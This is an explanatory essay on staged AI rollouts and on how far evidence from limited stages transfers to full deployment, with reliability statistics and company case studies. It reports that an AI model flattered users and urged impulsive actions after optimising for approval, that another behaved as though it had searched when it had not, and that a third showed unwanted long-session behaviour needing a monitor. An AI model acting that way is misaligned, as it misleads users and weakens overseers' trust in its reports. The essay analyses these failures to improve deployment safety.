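# Designing staged AI rollouts whose evidence transfers to full deployment

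## What is a staged AI rollout meant to prove?

In a staged rollout, a developer releases an AI system to successively larger groups of people, watching what happens and widening access if nothing serious goes wrong. Each period of use by a defined, limited group is a stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the time before each expansion as a chance to lower risk by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. It finds no standard length for that interval. Substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

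A large developer usually gives a new chatbot to its own staff first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that companies often use the most advanced systems internally before any outside release, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. Invited testers come next, and many of them do red-teaming, which means trying to make the system fail. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

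Then the developer may run a canary release, sending a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1 percent, to the new version and comparing the results with those of the old one. Beforehand, it sets rollback triggers, which are results bad enough to return users to the old version. General release follows. Companies skip, merge and add steps. In 2026, some releases began with a small group of selected outsiders. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (eNCA, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

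An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes between February and November 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay gave the company time to analyse risks and to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. OpenAI's monitoring found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse, and when the company released the largest model, it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

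### Limiting harm and producing evidence

A stage limits the harm a faulty system can do while the developer looks for faults, and it produces evidence for deciding whether to widen access. People easily confuse these two purposes because the same waiting period serves both.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stage that served both purposes. Staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it, and then restored access for a limited group. Over the next several weeks, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

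A failure during a stage is stronger evidence about full deployment than a period without failures. The failure shows that the system can go wrong in that way, and unless somebody fixes it, the public will probably encounter it too. A period without failures depends not only on the system but also on who used it, for what, and under what supervision. Several weeks without failures among OpenAI's own employees, with a monitor ready to intervene, are decent evidence about further use under the same conditions but weak evidence about use by anyone else. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

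A stage can limit harm effectively and still produce almost no evidence about full deployment. Suppose a bank gives a new assistant to forty employees for two weeks and has a supervisor read every exchange. Not much can go wrong, but the bank learns almost nothing about how the assistant would respond to a customer who is behind on the mortgage and writes to it at two in the morning. Favourable small-scale results can also mislead large developers, as they misled OpenAI before it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

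The two purposes of a stage, limiting harm and predicting how full release will go, partly conflict by nature. Trusted users, small numbers, short trials and close supervision keep a stage safe, but they also make it less like full release. Only full release would be perfectly representative, and it would bring all the harm that stages are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* supports iterative deployment, arguing that developers must learn from real use because theory alone cannot predict every problem. But it also warns that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

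### The argument from a clean stage

The target population is the users, uses and conditions of the full deployment that a claim is about. Transfer is the degree to which a finding from a stage holds for that population. The representativeness gap is the part of the difference between a stage's results and those full deployment would produce that comes from how the two settings differ rather than from chance.

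A hazard is a way the system could cause harm, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Prevalence is how often a failure occurs, and it needs a unit, such as conversations or users. If failures occur at random in 0.01 percent of conversations, about 1 percent of users who have 100 conversations a year will encounter a failure that year. Ziosi and colleagues define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards.

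A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The "stated use" matters. In the definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes over from older safety engineering, the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A stage is one operating environment and full release is another, so evidence from the stage needs an argument to carry it across. Spelled out, the usual argument runs:

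1. During the stage, users had a certain number of conversations and nobody recorded a serious failure.
2. If a serious failure had happened, somebody would have recorded it.
3. The number of conversations was large enough that a clean record would be unlikely if serious failures were common enough to matter.
4. Serious failures will be no more frequent in the target population than in the stage.
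5. At that frequency, the harm from full use stays within a level that the developer or a regulator has agreed to accept.

If all five claims hold, the risk at full release is acceptable. The record of the stage supplies only the first, and the developer has to defend the other four separately.

Failures can be hard to detect. A tenant who follows a chatbot's bad legal advice and loses the flat may never connect the two events, let alone report them. Reviewers also tend to record the kinds of failure they have thought of. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety, especially about failures that are hard to predict and very damaging. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous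 for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

The assumption about sample size is statistical, and rare failures require large samples. The last assumption depends on how much harm someone decides is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include one. That margin would be the natural place to account for doubts about transfer.

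Transfer, the fourth line, requires only that the failure rate at full release be no higher than the rate in the stage, or higher by a factor that the developer can bound. A stage harsher than ordinary use could therefore support the argument well, but most early stages are gentler.

Google DeepMind made a related argument that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, could not lead to severe harm in any deployment inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether a company that builds products on such a model could reuse the argument. It finds that the company could do so only to a limited extent, because the argument covered Google's internal deployments and relied on oversight that customers don't get with the model. The paper also lists unresolved objections to the original argument.

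### Six differences between a stage and full release

A staged rollout can fail to represent full deployment because the two differ in who uses the system, what users ask, how hostile they are, how long they use it, or how many use it at once, or because the product changes.

The first people to use an AI system in a staged rollout may differ from those who use it later. Engineers who test their employer's chatbot know that it can invent a reference, so they check. A fourteen-year-old with an essay due in the morning may copy the reference without checking. The same people may also ask different questions over time. Staff at an accounting firm might ask an assistant about invoices in October and tax returns in April. The 2021 survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends independent audits during staged releases but acknowledges that these releases may not reveal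 every use.

People tend to start attacking an AI system once it is publicized. Customers invited to try a hotel's booking assistant want to book a room. After launch, somebody will try to talk the assistant into giving them a free week, and if the trick works, they will post it for others to copy.

The length of a rollout matters because users change over time. A person who tries a companion chatbot for two weeks has little time to become dependent on it, but someone who has talked to it every evening for months may have stopped calling friends. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers test many controls on a model's behaviour over short interactions, while the most severe harms can build up gradually.

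Some problems appear only when many people use a system at once. A navigation app that sends one driver down a quiet side street saves that driver five minutes, but if it sends two thousand drivers there, the street jams. Statisticians call it interference when one person's use of a system changes other people's outcomes. A trial with a few hundred drivers spread over a city would not produce that jam.

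Finally, the system tested may differ from the one released. For example, an office might try an assistant that can read the calendar, but by general release the assistant might also be able to send invitations. According to the OECD page, GPT-4o's outside testers worked with snapshots of the model from different points in its training and safety work. The conditions of use also change, even when the model does not. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasises close monitoring of the model's behaviour while staff are using it, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once the public is using it.

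### How a stage gets the total wrong

Some arithmetic shows where these differences do their damage. Divide all use of the system into strata, meaning subgroups of users or uses that the developer samples and reports separately. The total failure rate is the sum over strata of each one's share of use times its failure rate:

total rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + … + (shareₙ × rateₙ)

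A stage can therefore mislead because its shares are wrong, its rates are wrong, or some strata are missing. The following example uses an imaginary general-purpose assistant, invented numbers, and a stage large enough that chance variation can be ignored. Failure rates are per 100,000 conversations.

| Stratum | Share of stage | Share of full release | Failure rate in stage | Failure rate at full release |
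|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks | 97% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Health and personal advice | 3% | 18% | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts at misuse | 0% | 2% | no data | 500 |

The failure rate per 100,000 conversations is 0.97 + 0.30 = 1.27 during the stage and 0.8 + 3.6 + 10 = 14.4 at full release. With ten million conversations a day, the developer expects 127 failures a day from the staged rate but gets 1,440.

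The gap of 13.13 per 100,000 is the sum of three errors. Too few people in the stage asked for advice, which accounts for 1.33. Another 1.8 comes from advice conversations going wrong half as often in the stage as in full deployment, say because they were shorter. The remaining 10 comes from the stratum missing from the stage, although it makes up only one conversation in fifty in full deployment.

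Wrong shares are the easiest of these errors to correct. Reweighting combines the strata in the proportions of the target population instead of those of the stage, which removes the 1.33 but leaves the other errors. It requires a reasonable estimate of the proportions at full release. One source for that estimate is past use, which is also used in deployment simulation, where earlier user conversations are replayed with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release.

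A wrong rate is harder to notice because the stage does produce a number for the stratum, and that number looks like a measurement. The developer could collect many more conversations about health by recruiting an enriched cohort, a sample that deliberately over-represents risky users or uses. The estimate of 10 would become more precise, but it would not rise to 20 if the new recruits also kept their conversations short.

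A missing stratum has no data to reweight. The developer can collect the data or record the gap in a scope statement, a written account of which hazards a stage can and cannot provide evidence about.

How finely the developer divides the strata determines which of these errors it makes. If "advice" is one stratum, a two-week trial gives a rate that is too low. If "advice to people in their sixth month of use" is a separate stratum, the same trial leaves that row of the results empty. The system and the evidence are the same in both cases, but an empty row is much easier to notice than a rate that is half what it should be.

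A stage can also overstate the failure rate. One full of red-teamers will usually produce more failures per conversation than the public will encounter, which biases an estimate of prevalence but doesn't weaken an argument that needs only an upper limit.

The calculation assumes that each stratum's failure rate is fixed, which isn't true under interference. The navigation app's failure rate among commuters depends on how many commuters have the app, so a trial of 300 drivers cannot measure the rate at full deployment, however finely the developer divides those drivers into strata.

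## What have small AI releases failed to reveal?

The arithmetic above assumes that developers notice every failure during a stage and act on what they find, but they don't always do either. In a sampling failure, the fault rarely or never appears during the stage because the people, uses or conditions differ from those of full release. In a measurement failure, the fault appears, but the developer isn't measuring anything that would reveal it. In a decision failure, somebody sees a sign of the fault, but the developer goes ahead anyway.

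Only a sampling failure is a representativeness gap in the strict sense. To tell it from other failures, we can ask whether the fault would still have got through if the same stage, with the same measurements, had included a perfect cross-section of future users. If so, the sample wasn't the problem. Companies have described four releases in enough detail to apply this test.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

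In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

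Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on prepared prompts without live users), and the results generally looked good. It then ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared them with users on the old one by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The participants liked the update. Four employees told the New York Times that participants were also more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

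OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, and some reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI writes that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well. If the three employees are right, it overruled a specific concern about sycophancy, not just a vague unease. Its launch checks included no sycophancy test, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

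The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The main problem with OpenAI's A/B test was probably how it measured success, rather than its choice of participants. They were ChatGPT users on the live product, which made them much closer to the target population than employees would have been. But people often like being agreed with, so a test scored on approval can register sycophancy as an improvement. Doubling the number of participants would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update had also added a similar signal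 to training, a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured something the model had learned to maximise. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

After release, users could complain in their own words and post examples. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. A count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't convey that kind of detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users hated the update, which doesn't settle what the others thought. Perhaps most still liked it, in which case the A/B result did transfer to full deployment, but the test had measured the wrong thing.

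An A/B test can also miss a fault that both versions share. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. That count isn't limited to the few days when the April update was live, so it is weak evidence about the update itself. But it suggests that comparing each version with the one before was a poor way to find this kind of harm.

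Length of use, one of the six differences, played some part. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It was also seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. This phase should produce more of the detailed comments that the A/B test lacked, although relying on volunteers introduces its own bias.

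User approval was still hard to rely on as a guide after the update was gone. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back when users objected, and retired it in February 2026. Some of the users who objected preferred its conversational style.

Developers can now measure sycophancy much better, but the results depend heavily on test conditions. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, includes 390 sycophancy samples for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model failed 107 of them (27 percent) with a baseline prompt and 12 (3 percent) with a prompt designed to keep it factual. A developer that tests with one prompt and releases with another could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of nine.

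### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can read and edit a user's files and run commands. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Period in effect | Evidence before release | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
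| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found the tool less intelligent and preferred the old default |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session |
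| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing with no decline | A broader evaluation showed a 3 percent drop |

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

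The bug in idle sessions is the clearest sampling failure of the three. When Claude works through a task, the software normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

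A programmer who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug. Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version from the public, one built for testing new features, and an internal server experiment made the problem harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

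Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the harm from the length limits, which told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task required more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed the 3 percent drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have run these tests before release. It considered the drop serious enough to withdraw the instruction at once.

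Anthropic knew from its tests that the medium reasoning effort setting was slightly less capable. It judged that users would accept this for shorter waits and explained the change inside the product, but users disagreed. This was a decision failure, though a milder one than OpenAI's, because Anthropic hadn't dismissed an alarm. Making the setting more visible didn't solve the problem, because most users stayed with the default.

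InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read a file, run a command and so on). Laurenzo found that Claude was shifting from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms it describes match. Records of full working sessions showed a pattern that staff use and standard tests had not revealed.

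Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build, which directly addresses the sampling failure. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change. Changes that might make the model less capable would get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. The bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse seven months before the Claude Code complaints began.

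From 5 August, the company's routing software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the follow-up to a misrouted message tended to go to the same server.

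The effect also varied by where customers bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent. A company that had tried Claude through either service would have had little reason to suspect the problems Anthropic's direct customers were having.

Anthropic introduced the other two bugs in late August. A faulty configuration on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so the answer to a question in English might include Thai or Chinese characters. The other bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and it sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word. An older workaround had been hiding this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying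 problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic says its engineers normally check changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, then deploy them first to small "canary" groups. It doesn't report how large those groups were, whether all three changes went to them first, or what those deployments showed. The case is therefore evidence that a company with a canary process still let these faults through, but it doesn't measure how well canary releases catch faults.

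Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Anthropic says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation can hide a real change. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in traffic.

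Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. So even when a rollout stage records a failure, the people who could diagnose it may not be allowed to read the record. Detailed user reports helped isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

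These were mainly measurement failures, since the faults were present in live traffic for days or weeks before anyone identified them. The routing bug also shows that a system can change after a stage ends. A perfect study of the traffic on 6 August would have found a problem affecting fewer than one request in a hundred, but it could not have revealed the change that came on 29 August. Anthropic's main remedy was to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Some engineers wanted more ordinary software testing instead. Mike Hearn, whose comment appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His objection is fair for the compiler bug, because once engineers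 had isolated the fault, a short program could reproduce it without any users.

### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

Google's release is older, but it is the best example of a stage in which people asked the wrong questions. AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above search results. For about a year, people could opt in to an experimental version called the Search Generative Experience. 9to5Google (2024) recalled that it answered many questions more efficiently than links, with "pretty good accuracy". In May 2024, Google opened the feature to everyone searching in the United States. It expected to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

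Within days, people were sharing absurd answers. One overview treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google explains in *AI Overviews* that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before. Hardly any web pages covered the subject, and one that did was satire republished by a geological software company. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum.

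Google says it had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of search traffic. A sample of typical queries leaves out odd ones almost by definition. The publicity probably also attracted hostile use, since Google reports nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Much of what went wrong came from two of the six differences, what users ask and how hostile they are.

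Google published no results from the opt-in year, so outsiders can't tell whether similar answers appeared then and went unreported. It was also defending a product under ridicule, and it stressed that many of the screenshots were fake. Its most reassuring figure is that fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies prohibit harmful, obscene and certain other content, but an answer can be wrong without violating them. Google also counted each query once, however many people typed it.

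The earlier tests of AI Overviews may have estimated accuracy on ordinary searches well but missed a small group of queries that caused most of the damage to the product's reputation. Google says AI Overviews are as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already displayed above its results. Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and forum material.

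### How much a better sample would have helped

The four cases contain eight faults, counting three each for Claude Code and the infrastructure. A more representative sample would probably have exposed two of them, the strange AI Overviews and the bug in idle sessions. The benefit is uncertain even for the idle-session bug, because Anthropic took about two weeks to fix it after releasing it to everyone. The change to reasoning effort was a misjudged trade-off. The other five were mainly failures of measurement, followed in GPT-4o's case by a bad decision.

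This count depends on some debatable classifications. A set of evaluation tasks is a sample of possible uses, so one could say that the tests of Claude's length limits sampled too few kinds of work. If Anthropic's canary groups used different hardware from most customers, some of the infrastructure faults would also count as sampling failures. But the GPT-4o problem can't plausibly be classified as one of unrepresentative users.

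Microsoft has also relied on weak measurement. According to ACM Queue, Brendan Burns of Microsoft said at a 2025 engineering conference that the company checked new models in the interface of Azure, its cloud service, by having other language models judge the output and by looking at whether enough employees had given it the equivalent of a thumbs-up. Such checks can catch outrageous answers, but they don't measure quality on a clear scale, and a broader mix of employees wouldn't change that.

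### A selected record

Four published failures can't show how often limited stages fail. Google wrote its account because of the attention the errors had received, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Faults that users never noticed produced no postmortem, and stages that work usually don't produce one either. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and put only a handful through A/B tests, and there is no public list of the faults that ruled out the others. OpenAI's account of the long-running model whose access it paused, described earlier, is a rare published example of limited use exposing a problem in time.

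These accounts also come from the companies themselves. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems, but InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't address another complaint from users, that Claude Code was handing tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expected. In OpenAI's case, the public learned about the Slack channel and the sycophancy of the restored version only through reporters.

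A count of releases gives only a rough denominator for a failure rate. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. The April update is the only one it is known to have withdrawn for sycophancy, but the others can't all be counted as successes, because the March version had a milder form of the same fault and stayed in use.

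## What can a limited stage say about rare failures?

A rare failure may not occur in a limited stage because the stage is smaller than the full release. This holds even if the developer avoids every problem described so far. The participants could be a perfect cross-section of future users and use the system exactly as the public will, and reviewers could notice every failure that occurs, but the stage could still be too small for a rare one to appear.

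### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one user encounters a certain failure. If users' outcomes are independent, the chance that n users all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

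The "95 percent" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur at most 5 percent of the time, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

| Users in a clean stage | Upper bound on the failure rate | People affected at that rate, among a billion | Chance that the stage reveals a hazard striking 1 user in 100,000 |
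|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72 million | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 99.995% |

If a pilot with 10,000 users ends without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. At the upper bound, 300,000 people among a billion users would be affected. A hazard that strikes 1 user in 100,000 would harm 10,000 of those billion people, but it has only about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of appearing in the pilot.

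The same method works when the stage records failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Missed failures can raise the bound more. If users report only one failure in ten and nobody finds the rest, a stage with no reports supports a bound of 30/n, or 3 million people in the example above.

The trials also have to be independent, so the choice of unit matters. Suppose 10,000 users have 50 conversations each. If a failure strikes conversations at random, as a garbled word might, a developer can reasonably count 500,000 trials and divide 3 by that. But if the failure is that the chatbot encourages delusions, and only a few users are prone to them, then 50 conversations with someone who isn't prone to delusions reveal little more than one would. The effective number of trials is then closer to 10,000.

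*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who allows that test results may be correlated. If the assessor is certain that the system has some fault, a long enough run of clean tests can reduce their confidence in it. Intuitively, a very long run of successes can start to look like one test repeated many times. This doesn't happen if the assessor believes the system might have no faults. For example, an assessor who is 70 percent sure that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults gains confidence with every clean test, up to a ceiling. That belief can be reasonable for a simple protection system, but not for something as complex as a large language model.

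### A threshold for unknown kinds of failure

The rule of three suits a failure that the developer has named in advance and will recognise the first time it appears. Finding a new kind of failure takes more data, because a single odd response is easy to overlook or dismiss.

OpenAI researchers worked out how much more for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model released in March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mainly test whether replaying old conversations can forecast a new model's failures. They also preregistered a prediction, meaning that they filed it publicly before looking at the results. It was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate. They calculated that rate as follows:

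1. The sample contains about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.
2. A new type has to occur at least 10 times in the sample for the researchers to count on finding it.
3. There are at most 10 new types.
4. The chance that any type at or above the threshold rate occurs fewer than 10 times must be no more than 5 percent. Divided equally among 10 types, that allows 0.5 percent for each.
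5. The threshold is the lowest rate that meets this condition.

For a 99.5 percent chance of at least 10 occurrences, the expected number must be about 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, or roughly 0.003 percent.

The rule of three would give a bound of only 0.43 in 100,000 for the same sample, nearly seven times lower. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences instead of one, which raises the expected number of occurrences needed from 3 to 15.7. Allowing for ten types raises it further, to 20. Under the same rules, a pilot with 10,000 conversations could rule out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 1 conversation in 500.

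The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type, as predicted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion assumes the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times. If it overlooked one such type in five, the chance of missing a type would be about 20 percent, far above the 5 percent allowed, and a larger sample wouldn't necessarily help. A retrospective test offers some support for the assumption. In that test, the audit method found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

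The sample also left out some GPT-5.4 traffic, including temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts or from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. So the threshold applies only to the remaining traffic.

Whether 2.86 in 100,000 is low enough depends on the harm. In a product that handles ten million conversations a day, a behaviour just under this threshold could occur about 286 times a day. That may be tolerable for calculator hacking but not for help with a poisoning. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10 percent, because the simulation is a tenth of the size needed to expect one occurrence.

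### The limits of testing alone

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their earlier work on whether anyone could show that software met them.

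That work, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considers software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. An observer who starts with no idea of its failure rate should give it this chance of running for another t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the observer has even odds of another 1,000. To have even odds of a billion clean hours, the observer would first need to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

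Suppose a stage runs for four weeks without a serious failure, and full release then brings a thousand times as much use. Public use will equal the stage's total use in about forty minutes. Under the formula, an observer who started with no other knowledge should expect a 50% chance of the first serious failure within that time, even if the stage represented the public perfectly.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

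Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality before we could be 95 percent confident that their fatality rate is no higher. This figure again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 fatalities per mile is about 275 million miles.

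Fixing faults during a stage improves the system, but with diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and each later repair removes a rarer one. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

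A repair can also add a new fault. Strictly, the old version's clean record is evidence only about the old version, so the developer needs some reason to believe that the repair did no damage. If a developer retrains a model in the third week of a four-week stage, the stage provides one week of direct evidence about the retrained model.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many more tests in parallel. Butler and Finelli thought it rarely affordable to test more than ten copies of an expensive system, while a popular chatbot can have thousands of conversations at once. If a product handles ten million conversations a day, a stage that receives 1 percent of them collects 3 million in thirty days. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million. That bound is much tighter than a pilot of 10,000 users can provide, but it still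 allows for ten failures a day at full release.

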